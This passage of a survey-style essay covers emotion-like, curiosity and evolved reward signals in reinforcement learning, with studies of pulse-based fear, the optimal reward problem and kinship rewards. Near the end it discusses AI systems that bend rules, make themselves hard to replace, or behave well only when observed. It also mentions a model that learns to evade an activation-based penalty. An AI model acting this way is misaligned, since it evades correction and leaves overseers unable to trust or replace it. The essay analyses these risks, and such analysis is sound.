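where λ (lambda) sets the balance between getting the job done and staying calm. Suppose driving fast beside a wall gives a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse of 0.2, while driving more slowly in the open gives 0.5 and 0.9. With λ at 1, the agent prefers to speed past the wall. With λ at 0.25, speeding is worth 0.35 and driving slowly 0.8.

Each agent's task was to keep up its speed, get far from the start, or reach a goal. A crash ended the attempt with a reward of −10. On average over ten training runs, agents trained on a mixture of the two rewards learned all three tasks faster than agents trained on the task reward alone. A λ of about 0.25 worked best. When the pulse reward dominated, the agents avoided crashing by hardly moving, as we would expect when a designer substitutes an anticipation of danger for the reward.

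One remedy was to reduce the weight given to fear over time. McDuff and Kapoor set λ to 1 − 1/n in the nth attempt, so the pulse-based fear signal had all the weight in the first attempt and only 2 percent by the fiftieth. This agent learned to avoid crashes sooner than the one with λ fixed at 0.25.

To test whether the network had merely learned to measure the distance to the wall, McDuff and Kapoor trained another agent with the exact distance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, in place of the pulse. It did worse on the speed task. They think the pulse also reflected dangers such as turning too fast, which is plausible but hard to confirm from a single comparison with one formula for distance. The main results used the network trained on one driver, whose pulse was the hardest of the four to predict, although the team reports similar results with the others.

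The agent had no bodily state of its own. Its fear was a prediction of human drivers' pulse, which makes it similar to a reward model trained on human preferences. The pulse data came from sensors on the drivers' fingers, so the drivers didn't have to state their judgments.

### Rewards found by selection

McDuff and Kapoor chose fear in advance. In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016) asked whether something like an emotion would emerge without being designed in. They started from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from a person's evaluations of an event, such as whether it is new, whether it is pleasant and whether she can cope with it. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) had already built rewards by hand from four such evaluations. In the 2016 study, they instead used genetic programming, a method that evolves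 formulas.

Each agent in the first generation had a different formula for its reward, made from quantities such as how often it had visited a place. The agents hunted prey in small grid worlds where they could not perceive everything they needed to know. Those that caught the most prey passed on their formulas, and the program recombined and altered the rest. From the successful formulas, the team extracted five signals:

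- the reward from the task that an action was likely to bring
- the action's long-term value
- how good the action was compared with the best one available
- how predictable its result was
- how new the resulting state was

Agents in larger worlds modeled on Pac-Man also did better with a weighted sum of these signals than with the task reward alone. Sequeira and colleagues then compared the five signals with the evaluations in appraisal theory and found that several corresponded.

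The correspondence is less surprising than it sounds, because the formulas could only combine quantities that the researchers supplied. These included visit counts and estimated values, so signals for novelty and value were likely to appear. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019) objects more broadly that emotional appraisals in these agents are standard learning techniques under new names, such as "appraisal of novelty" for an exploration bonus.

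Sequeira's team could accept this. If emotions are evolution's versions of the same techniques, we should expect the overlap. But then the emotional vocabulary gives an engineer nothing new to build, and it can mislead. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses "anxiety" for an agent whose reward includes a penalty for having little control over events, and "mania" for one penalized for having a lot, but a person with anxiety has much more than a penalty term.

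### Emotion as a change of priorities

Fear also makes people drop what they were doing. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main function of emotion. The paper's agent lives on a three-by-three grid with one fruit tree and one box of one to three batteries. It starts with 6 units of energy, and every action uses 1. Picking fruit counts as an achievement, and a battery refills the agent's energy. The game ends when the agent runs out of energy or calls for help.

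Training had two stages. A first network learned two estimates for every action: Q₁, the future reward from fruit, and Q₂, the future reward from energy. Given a pair of weights, it picks the action with the highest

w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂

The team then froze this network and trained a second one to choose the weights at every step. The second network's only reward was 1 for each step the agent stayed alive, and the team did not specify when energy should matter more than fruit.

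| How the agent set its priorities | Steps survived | Fruit collected |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to change the weights | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| Rule: energy while any batteries remain, then fruit | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Best fixed weights (half and half) | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Rule: energy when down to 3 units or fewer, otherwise fruit | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| No weights, trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

In a typical game, the second network put nearly all the weight on energy until the agent had taken a battery, then shifted it to fruit, and shifted it back as energy ran low. The learned priorities clearly beat fixed ones, but they beat a one-line rule about batteries by less than half a step.

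The agent trained directly on survival probably could not have done better. A player that waits until its last unit of energy before taking each battery survives 6 + 5k steps, where k is the number of batteries. If one, two and three batteries are equally likely, the average is 16 steps.

Liu and colleagues value their agent partly because it also collected fruit, which the survival agent almost never did. But the fruit collection seems to be a by-product of keeping the game going. Once the batteries were gone, an agent that prioritized only energy tended to call for help, which ended the game. Switching priority to fruit kept the agent playing, and 93 percent of the moments when fruit had full priority occurred with no batteries left.

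They do not claim that the agent feels anything. They also distinguish their method from using emotion as a reward, because the weights only determine which of the existing goals the agent pursues at a given moment. The design is easy to inspect because two numbers show the agent's current priorities. In a larger world, an agent with a third goal, safety, again lasted almost as long as one trained only to survive (14.8 steps against 16.3).

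### Curiosity and rare rewards

Curiosity is probably the feeling that engineers have used most, because it solves a practical problem. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves between rooms and collects keys and torches, and points come only after a long series of correct moves. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never scores, so it has nothing to learn from. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, review intrinsic rewards that can guide an agent in the meantime. One of them is for being wrong:

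r = ‖f(s′) − f(ŝ′)‖²

Here ŝ′ is the state the agent predicted, s′ is the state that followed, and f reduces each to a list of features. The double bars with the square mean the squared distance between the two lists. A familiar room yields less reward than a new one because the agent predicts it better. Designers can also reward novelty directly, for example with 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state. The reward is then 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Designers usually add the curiosity reward to the game's score, with a weight for each.

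These rewards worked well for a time. Agents with a prediction-error reward explored levels of Super Mario Bros. and the shooting game Doom. In 2018 an OpenAI agent that earned reward for novelty passed the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without seeing anyone play. A later method, Go-Explore, doesn't use curiosity rewards. According to *Play with Emotion*, the original version keeps an archive of the states it has reached, picks one at random, returns the game to that state and tries random actions from there. Returning to an earlier state is easy in a game that can be saved and reloaded, but much harder with a robot.

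Language models have less need for artificial curiosity because pretraining makes rewards less rare. A model trained on a lot of mathematics will solve some problems on its early attempts, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Curiosity would still matter for problems that the model never solves and for agents that learn without human text.

A well-known weakness of the prediction-error reward is that the agent stops to watch any part of a simulated world that displays random noise. The noise stays rewarding because the agent can never learn to predict it. An example with invented numbers compares a puzzle that the agent can gradually learn with a screen of static.

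| Visit | Prediction error, puzzle | Prediction error, static | Improvement, puzzle | Improvement, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers static to a learnable puzzle from the second visit on. An agent rewarded for improvement, which researchers call learning progress, prefers the puzzle and moves on once it has learned it. Small improvements are hard to measure reliably, though, and the agent can't know in advance whether a puzzle on which it has made no progress will start to make sense on the tenth visit.

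Another remedy changes f. In the intrinsic curiosity module, a second network predicts which action the agent took between two successive states. The features that help with this prediction are the things the agent can affect, so static is excluded. Aubret and colleagues point out that the agent also ignores consequences that appear only several steps later, and that it can still get stuck on noise it produces itself, for example by using a remote control that switches a television to a random channel.

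Belikov discusses a reward that avoids this trap, empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next:

empowerment reward = H(next state) − H(next state, given the action)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If an agent in the middle of a room chooses equally among four moves that lead to four different squares, the first term is 2 bits and the second is 0, so the reward is 2 bits. In front of the television, both terms are equally large, so the reward is 0. But an agent with this reward can settle in a small area where it has many options and never explore the rest of the world.

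None of these rewards takes danger into account. The humanoid that jumped off a cliff in the experiments on surprise was seeking novelty. Animals are curious too, but fear and pain limit what they explore.

### Are emotions an inherited value function?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks emotions may supply something that language models lack. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel about a man who lost all emotion through "a stroke or an accident". The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in a way that is "hardcoded by evolution", and that people may need this to be effective in the world.

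Sutskever connects this with AI because models now attempt long tasks. A model may take thousands of steps before a checker scores its solution, and in the simplest kind of training it learns nothing until then. A good value function would signal early that an approach to a proof was hopeless, much as it signals a wrong turn to a rat in a maze. Sutskever also thinks that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple. He concedes that an agent could do all the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

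He did not name the patient, but the details fit a man known as EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. EVR's brain damage came from surgery, not a stroke or an accident. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* reports that removing a large tumor damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. He had been a successful accountant, and according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, his intelligence and memory remained above average. But he divorced twice in two years and drifted from job to job.

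Sutskever had the main symptoms right, although in the original report EVR spent hours choosing restaurants, not socks. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes the report at length. EVR would compare seating plans and menus, drive to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still fail to choose. He also put all his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation, against his family's warnings, and went bankrupt.

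The claim that patients lose all emotion has the weakest support. Messimeris and colleagues reviewed group studies of patients with damage to this region and found little evidence that they lose pleasure. One study did find that patients reported less happiness, but in a larger study of combat veterans, those with damage on both sides were no more likely than others to have lost the capacity for pleasure. In a gambling task, patients enjoyed winning money as much as other people did. Their most consistent difficulty was revising values they had already learned. For example, after eating their fill of one food, they kept choosing the symbol that led to it.

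That finding supports what Sutskever suggested about value functions better than what he suggested about emotions. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes an experiment with similar implications, in which such patients kept choosing cards from losing decks. They did just as badly when the losses came immediately and the gains came later, which suggested to the experimenters that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad, rather than unusually tempted by gains. However, Messimeris and colleagues note that people with damage elsewhere in the brain also do poorly on the task.

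*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes MJ, a patient whose assault left him with damage to the same region as EVR, on both sides of the brain. Like EVR, he was slow to choose in restaurants and could take more than half an hour over a menu. Yet his mood and motivation were normal, and he had kept his job. In a betting game he won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy participants, who averaged about £14. He picked the winning option about as often as they did, but he placed his large bets when his chances were good, and his previous bet influenced him less. MJ is only one patient, as EVR was, but his case suggests that indecision doesn't require a loss of emotion.

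*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) suggests that the man's brain damage might have impaired his thinking as well as his feelings, in which case the missing emotions need not have caused his bad decisions. It also disputes that emotions are simple, since most people would struggle to explain how shame differs from guilt. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* treats the case as evidence that evolution's designs can be robust, because much of the man's life went on as before. That description is generous, since he went bankrupt and divorced twice.

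There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that evolution hardcodes values. Experience overwrites a value estimate but leaves an inherited reward unchanged. Suppose a child is born with a value of −10 for being near spiders, and every spider she meets is harmless. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate rises to −5 after one encounter, −2.5 after two and about −0.3 after five. Hunger, however, persists as we would expect of a reward. Sutskever himself notes that it misleads people who live among plentiful food, and a lifetime of meals doesn't correct it.

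Marblestone's account avoids this problem because in it, animals inherit the training signals. An inherited reaction can still look like a value estimate if it comes before the harm, as when a mouse flees from an expanding shadow. Sutskever's word "modulate" is compatible with this, since an inherited circuit could keep adjusting a learned value function. But his suggestion is too vague for an engineer to work out which signals to build.

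### Emotions inside language models

Language models have no inherited feelings, but they learn a great deal about emotion. Keeping track of whether a character is frightened, for example, helps a model predict the next word of a ghost story. A pattern of activity inside the network that carries such information is called a representation. Researchers can look for a representation of fear by comparing the network's activity on frightening and calm passages, then artificially strengthen the pattern to see whether the model's behavior changes.

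*Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to make such representations part of how a system works. In one design, a language model plays a character and draws on a store of the character's memories. Each memory has one code for its meaning and another, a list of 128 numbers, for its emotional tone. The system retrieves memories that match a question in both subject and tone. Including tone raised accuracy from 37.5 to 50 percent in a test of whether the model reproduced the character's full personality type. The emotional code affected the answers, although a separate network had produced it.

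Their evidence that emotion can arise on its own is weaker. They point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which began remarking on sudden discoveries in its reasoning during reinforcement learning, and suggest that it may appear to feel satisfaction. But people write such remarks when they solve problems, and the model had learned from their text, so we can't tell from the remarks alone whether anything inside the model resembles satisfaction.

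A reward trains the network and normally comes from outside it, from a reward model or a checker. A model's internal representation of an emotion is not a reward, even when it clearly affects behavior. A model can represent terror while writing a ghost story and receive a high reward because the story is good, or represent joy while giving a wrong answer that scores 0. These representations are also active during ordinary use, when there is usually no reward.

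But a representation could play one of the other roles. If a pattern for desperation made a model more willing to cut corners, it would act like a change of priorities. If a pattern reliably appeared before failures, it would resemble a value estimate. A developer could also turn a representation into a reward by measuring how active a pattern for fear is and subtracting that amount from the score. The model might then learn to avoid whatever activates the pattern, or it might learn to represent danger in a way the measurement misses.

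### Could an agent built to feel pain suffer?

Simulated agents fail thousands of times while they learn, and developers can run many copies at once. If their pain resembled an animal's, training them could cause suffering on a large scale. This concern applies most directly to Man and Damasio's proposal for vulnerable robots, which are meant to have something equivalent to feelings.

One reply is that a negative reward is only a number. The mathematics supports this up to a point. Take an endless task in which damage yields −1 and everything else yields 0, and add 1 to every reward, so that damage yields 0 and everything else yields 1. Every value rises by 1/(1 − γ), and the prediction errors of a trained agent stay exactly the same:

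(r + 1) + γ(V(s′) + 1/(1 − γ)) − (V(s) + 1/(1 − γ)) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The two agents behave identically, but only one of them ever receives a negative reward. It would be odd if that one suffered and the other didn't, so a negative reward is probably not enough for suffering. The calculation doesn't rule out suffering in either agent, though. Suffering might depend on negative prediction errors, which both agents have, or on a state that the agent can't ignore and that overrides its other priorities. The more a designer copies what pain does in animals, the less reason there is to be confident that the agent feels nothing.

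Others reply that a machine can't be conscious. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences* argues that arguments for this view often assume their conclusion, and that nobody knows whether any AI has experiences. It recommends more research and inexpensive precautions, such as letting AI systems leave distressing conversations. Being able to leave would do little for an agent whose pain is part of its training, because the agent has to go through the pain to learn from it.

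Designers can often avoid the uncertainty about whether an agent suffers. Failure does a simulated agent no harm, so it can learn from a plain penalty or from a warning signal that fades, like the borrowed pulse signal, and there is little reason to give it anything closer to pain. A robot that has to protect a fragile body for years has more use for a signal it can't ignore, which makes the uncertainty harder to avoid.

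## Can reproduction serve as a reward?

No animal seems to learn from a reward for reproducing, although giving an agent such a reward might be the most direct way to imitate natural selection, which favors animals that reproduce. Mating can be rewarding because an animal senses it when it happens, but, as Marblestone pointed out, offspring come too late for the animal to learn from them.

Genes also spread through relatives. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would give his life for two brothers or eight first cousins. A brother shares on average half of a person's genes through common descent, and a first cousin an eighth. A reward that accurately measured an animal's fitness would have to rise whenever a distant cousin had a baby, even if the animal never met either of them.

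Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that learning can improve an animal's chances only if the animal is born with a way to judge how its actions affect its fitness. Their example is pain, since much of what hurts an animal also reduces its fitness. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, quoted by Singh, Lewis and colleagues in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible, but that an agent that understands less does better if it also values food and sex.

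### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem. The researcher picks a learning agent, a set of environments and a fitness measure F, and then looks for the reward function R that leads to the highest average fitness:

R* = argmax over R of E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole life of an agent that learns under R in an environment drawn at random, E[ ] is the average over such lives, and "argmax" means the R that makes this average largest. The agent receives R and never F. If the candidates include a reward for fitness itself, R* does at least as well as that reward and may do better.

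In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed from one life to the next. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness, and drinking added nothing. But a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and his coauthors tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned different numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one led to the most meals:

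| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Has just eaten, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Has just eaten, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The agent spends nearly all its time hungry, so the 0.04 difference between the top two rows matters most. It acts as a penalty for thirst. Every reward function that outperformed the best eating-only one included this kind of penalty. The agent did very poorly when eating earned a positive reward and everything else earned 0.

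The penalty helps the agent learn the value of drinking sooner. If only meals bring reward, a drink seems worthless at first, and its value has to spread back from a meal several steps later, which takes many trips. With the penalty, the agent's reward improves as soon as it drinks. Too large a penalty, however, makes the agent drink so often that it neglects food.

The reward function included only what was true in every lifetime, that water helps, and the agent had to learn where the water was. With unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for eating could have learned to drink, so the best reward differs from the fitness measure partly because the agent's lifetime is limited.

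### Making up for a learner's limits

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this explanation by varying how capable the agent was. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, and whenever the bird ate it, a new one appeared elsewhere. Each bird could plan a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm was never more than eight steps away. Birds with short plans ate many more worms if they also received a bonus for actions they hadn't taken recently. For birds that planned eight or more steps ahead, no bonus improved on a reward for worms alone.

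In another version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see the worm before reaching it. The bonus for an action was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same place.

| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for worms only | 0.09 |
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Rewarded for worms and for neglected actions | 745 |
| Keeps track of where it has already looked | 1,153 |

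The bird rewarded only for worms did worse than chance because it kept expecting food where it had found some before, and got stuck. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to a worm and 0.989 to the bonus. Taking an action the bird hadn't taken for a hundred steps therefore earned more than six times as much reward as a worm, although the fitness measure counted only worms. The canceling rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell devised could not have corrected this permanently, because they leave the best plan unchanged and this bird's best plan was based on an inaccurate model of the world.

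Singh's group found a comparable role for play. In their experiment, food was kept in boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than other things a hungry agent could do. Agents with this reward practiced on empty boxes, and when food appeared they could eat at nearly full speed. Singh and colleagues conclude that hunger and curiosity differ only in degree, because eating and play both predict reproductive success, though eating does so more directly.

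These worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on. The results show that agents can learn better from an indirect reward than from fitness itself, but they don't show how such a reward would evolve.

### Letting goals evolve

David Ackley and Michael Littman had already run such an evolution in 1991, without writing down a fitness measure. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe how it worked. Agents moved around a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and could reproduce once they had stored enough energy. Each agent inherited a small network that judged how good its situation was, and this network never changed during its life. A second network chose the agent's actions and learned from the reward

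r = E(now) − E(before)

where E is the first network's judgment. An agent born with the judgment that being near food is good thus received a reward for approaching food. E resembles a value function more than a reward function, but unlike the learned values described earlier, experience could not overwrite it.

Populations that both evolved and learned took longest to die out. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, while those that only evolved died out much sooner. In the longer runs, the inherited judgment about food mattered at first and then began to vary from agent to agent. By that time, agents were born with a tendency to approach food, so they no longer needed a reward to teach them this.

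The 1991 report included no statistical tests and left out settings such as the learning rate. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, with each run lasting up to 2,000 steps.

| Population | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
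| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning contributed more to survival than evolution did. Agents in the learning-only populations inherited nothing, so their judgments of good and bad were presumably random, but they lasted almost as long as agents with evolved judgments. This is weak support for evolved goals, though 2,000 steps may have been too few for evolution to have much effect. According to *Out of Control*, a popular account of Ackley's work, a successful agent in the original world could live for 25,000 steps. Survival rose to 1,277 steps when Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of if-then rules, which people may also find easier to read.

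In the 2000s, Kenji Doya's group in Japan tried evolution on physical robots. Their Cyber Rodents were small wheeled machines that recharged by catching battery packs and "mated" by exchanging program settings over an infrared link. Each offspring was a new set of these settings, loaded into an existing robot. Eiji Uchibe and Doya let some of the robots' rewards evolve but kept others fixed. As Singh and colleagues explain, the fixed rewards served as constraints on learning, while the evolved ones determined what the robot tried to maximize.

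### A reward made of relatives

Abrantes and his coauthors tried to do without evolved rewards and reward fitness directly. In their simulation, the program knows every agent's genes, so it can compute the kinship k between any two agents as the fraction of genes they share. An agent's reward at each step is its total kinship with everyone alive:

r = k(self, agent 1) + k(self, agent 2) + …

The sum includes the agent itself, with a kinship of 1. An agent with two children by an unrelated mate gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 2 per step. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the kinship that will survive it, discounted over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reward would be 10 if both children lived on indefinitely. The program can estimate it from the value functions of the surviving relatives, without running the future.

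This reward follows Haldane's arithmetic. An agent that dies loses the 1 per step it contributes itself, so it gains if its death saves more than two children.

In one version, five families competed for food on a grid, and the members of each family had identical genes. An agent could attack a neighbor and, if it killed the neighbor, take half its food. At first the agents attacked everyone. Once they had learned to gather enough food to reproduce, they met relatives more often and killed many of them. Later they spared their relatives and lived longer. Eventually, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their food. The families grew while the average lifespan fell.

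Agents trained this way formed larger populations than agents produced by a standard evolutionary algorithm, and consistently drove those agents to extinction when the two competed. The comparison somewhat favors the kinship reward, because the evolutionary algorithm was not built for worlds where competitors also change. The program also showed agents how closely related each visible neighbor was, so they didn't have to work out who their relatives were. Their genes were only labels, which never mutated and had no effect on body or behavior.

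The kinship reward used by Abrantes and colleagues takes less computing time than evolving a reward function, which requires many generations in which every agent has to learn. Their method requires only the learning. But it also requires reading every genome and counting the living agents. Animals have no access to such a count, and Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement limits their method to simulation.

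### Adjusting a reward during life

A cheaper alternative to evolution is to improve the reward function by small steps. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that does this while the agent is still living:

w ← w + η × (change in F per unit change in w)

Here w is one of the numbers in the reward function, such as the thirst penalty, and η (eta) is the step size. If a slightly higher penalty would have made the agent eat more, the program raises it. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* builds on this method because trying every possible reward function, as the 2009 experiments did, soon becomes impractical.

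In 2020, Zeyu Zheng, Satinder Singh and others extended the approach over many lifetimes. Each new agent started without skills, but the reward function carried over and kept improving. It came to reward agents for exploring early in life and then repeating what had worked.

A method like this works only if small changes to the reward affect the result. In the hungry-thirsty experiment, only a narrow range of thirst penalties beat a reward for eating alone. For a program that started far outside that range, small changes to the penalty might make no difference.

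### How fear and company evolved

Most of these methods rank agents by a score. Doya and Yuji Kanagawa replaced the score with births and deaths. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), an agent's energy and age determined its chances of dying and reproducing, so a reward function spread only if the agents that inherited it left descendants. Their *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) added predators.

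Their prey ate food scattered around a square world, and the predators ate prey. A newborn inherited four numbers from its single parent, with random mutations, and had to learn all its behavior from scratch under the reward

r = w_eat × food + 0.01 × w_act × effort + 0.1 × w_prey × nearness of prey + 0.1 × w_pred × nearness of predators

Nearness ranges from 0 to 1. A prey animal with a w_pred weight of −20 loses 1 unit of reward per step while a predator is at a nearness of 0.5. Kanagawa and Doya call a negative w_pred "fear". All four weights started close to 0.

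After about 500 generations of prey, fear of predators was dominant in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey were attracted to predators and strongly attracted to each other. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that living in groups had made individual fear less necessary. One run supports this. Its prey split into two lineages, one that stayed in larger groups and another that was more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two lived side by side for millions of steps before the solitary, fearful lineage became more numerous.

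When the researchers gave predators wider mouths, which made hunting easier, prey evolved more attraction to each other and more fear. When food was scarce, more prey evolved to avoid each other, probably because they competed for it.

Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with pits that took 10 units of energy from any agent that fell in. In all five runs they report, agents evolved an attraction to the pits rather than a fear of them, although many died nearby. Uneaten food had collected around the pits, and a well-fed agent could survive several falls. The researchers conclude that active hunting matters for the evolution of fear. That is plausible, but the pits were also less deadly than the predators, their number never changed, and they marked where the food was, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of hunting.

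The results exclude populations that died out. In the condition with the most food, the analysis included only 5 of 13 runs. The evolved rewards therefore come from worlds that happened to remain stable, and they might look different in the others.

### Could a designer use this?

Testing a candidate reward function takes at least one lifetime of learning, and usually many. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the optimal reward framework to compare rewards for agents with simulated pain. It tried 312,130 reward functions in each of two environments, with 300 lives apiece, or about 94 million lives per environment. Kanagawa and Doya's runs each took about 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor, even though their agents had very small networks and only four numbers to evolve. For a large language model, one lifetime would be a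 whole training run. Adjusting the reward in small steps takes far less computation, so it is more realistic for large systems.

The evolved reward also depends on the simulated world. A designer who put pits into a simulation to breed careful robots might get robots that like pits, if food happened to lie near them. That reward would work in the simulation but not in a real building, where holes in the floor have no food around them. Adding detail to the simulation helps only if the designer knows which details matter. When several kinds of agent evolve together, each also keeps changing the world for the others. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) notes that the behavior needed for survival may then change a great deal over time, so there may be no final reward function to extract.

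An even more basic difficulty is that selection favors whatever spreads. Ackley edited the genes of his evolved agents to exploit resources they had overlooked. *Out of Control* reports that the edited agents did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. Selection can also favor behavior that people would not want in a machine. Letting oneself be eaten was good for the families in the kinship simulation, but few people would want a household robot to treat its older companions as food.

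A designer can avoid this by choosing the fitness measure, as Singh and colleagues do, instead of leaving it to births and deaths. The search then favors rewards that lead to high scores on that measure. But the designer still has to specify the measure, and any mistake in it passes into the reward. If the measure counts meals, the search can select a reward that produces meals by any means the simulation allows. The optimal reward problem covers how to teach a limited agent to achieve a goal, but not how to state the goal. The agent may also fail to acquire the goal the reward was meant to teach.

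Some researchers use no rewards. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) let large populations of agents evolve through reproduction and mutation alone, with no learning objective, to see which behaviors emerge. This suits a study of evolution, but it gives a designer even less control over what they do.

### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems even if nobody sets out to breed them. Selection requires only that systems differ, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. Companies copy and build on the systems that serve them best. If a system that bends rules or makes itself hard to replace earns more than one that does neither, companies will build more like it, and those that hold back will fall behind their competitors.

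In the biological sense used here, a trait is selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whatever the motives of the agent that carries it. The old agents that gave up their lives for their families were selfish in this sense, because doing so helped copies of their own genes spread.

Biologists explain much unselfish behavior by kinship and the exchange of favors, but Hendrycks doubts that either would protect people. Kinship might fail because a person shares no genes with a simulated agent, so the person's survival would add 0 to the agent's kinship reward. Exchange works only as long as people can offer something that AI systems can't get more easily elsewhere.

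The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. People decide which systems to keep and can select for obedience and restraint, as breeders selected for tameness. Even a ruthless market might favor docile systems if customers want them. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

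The disagreement depends on whether people can remove selfish agents faster than those agents gain on the rest. Suppose 1 percent of the AI agents in use belong to a selfish variant that spreads 10 percent faster than the others in each round of copying. After 48 rounds, it makes up about half of them. If people find and remove 10 percent of the variant in each round, its growth relative to the others is 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and it slowly disappears. If they remove only 5 percent, its relative growth is 1.045, and it reaches half after about 104 rounds.

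So human selection can be imperfect as long as it outweighs the variant's advantage. This is easier if the selfish behavior is visible. Breeders can see whether a dog bites, but a system that behaves well only when observed would pass a similar test. It is also easier if the people choosing can afford to turn down a more profitable system, which depends on laws and competition rather than biology.

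Another reply is that the conditions for natural selection hold only loosely for AI models. The millions of copies of a model are identical, so there is no variation among them for selection to act on, and a developer can change a great deal from one model to the next. This weakens the comparison with animals, but it doesn't remove the pressure on developers, who still compete with each other and imitate what sells.

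Selection does not always favor a positive reward for eating. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, predators with the widest mouths often evolved a negative one, perhaps because it kept them from wiping out their prey. In a run where the reward for eating stayed high, the prey population collapsed and the predators died out.

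## Is one number enough to stand for many needs?

Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey inherited separate weights for food, effort, other prey and predators, but they learned from the sum of the four terms. Most reinforcement learning algorithms need such a total because they learn from one number at a time. But plenty of food does not help an animal dying of thirst, so a designer has to decide whether and how to combine an agent's needs.

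### "Reward is enough" and a reply

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could come from maximizing a single reward in a rich enough world. A squirrel that only minimizes its hunger has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead thieves. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected might lead an agent to study the tides, invent tools and start a company to collect pebbles. If they are right, the designer's choice of reward may not matter much.

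Sutton is a coauthor, but the new claim differs from his reward hypothesis, which holds that a reward can represent any goal. The new claim is about the abilities an agent picks up while pursuing a goal. AlphaZero is an important piece of evidence for it. The program learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every earlier move. Programmers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned all three because they all help to win.

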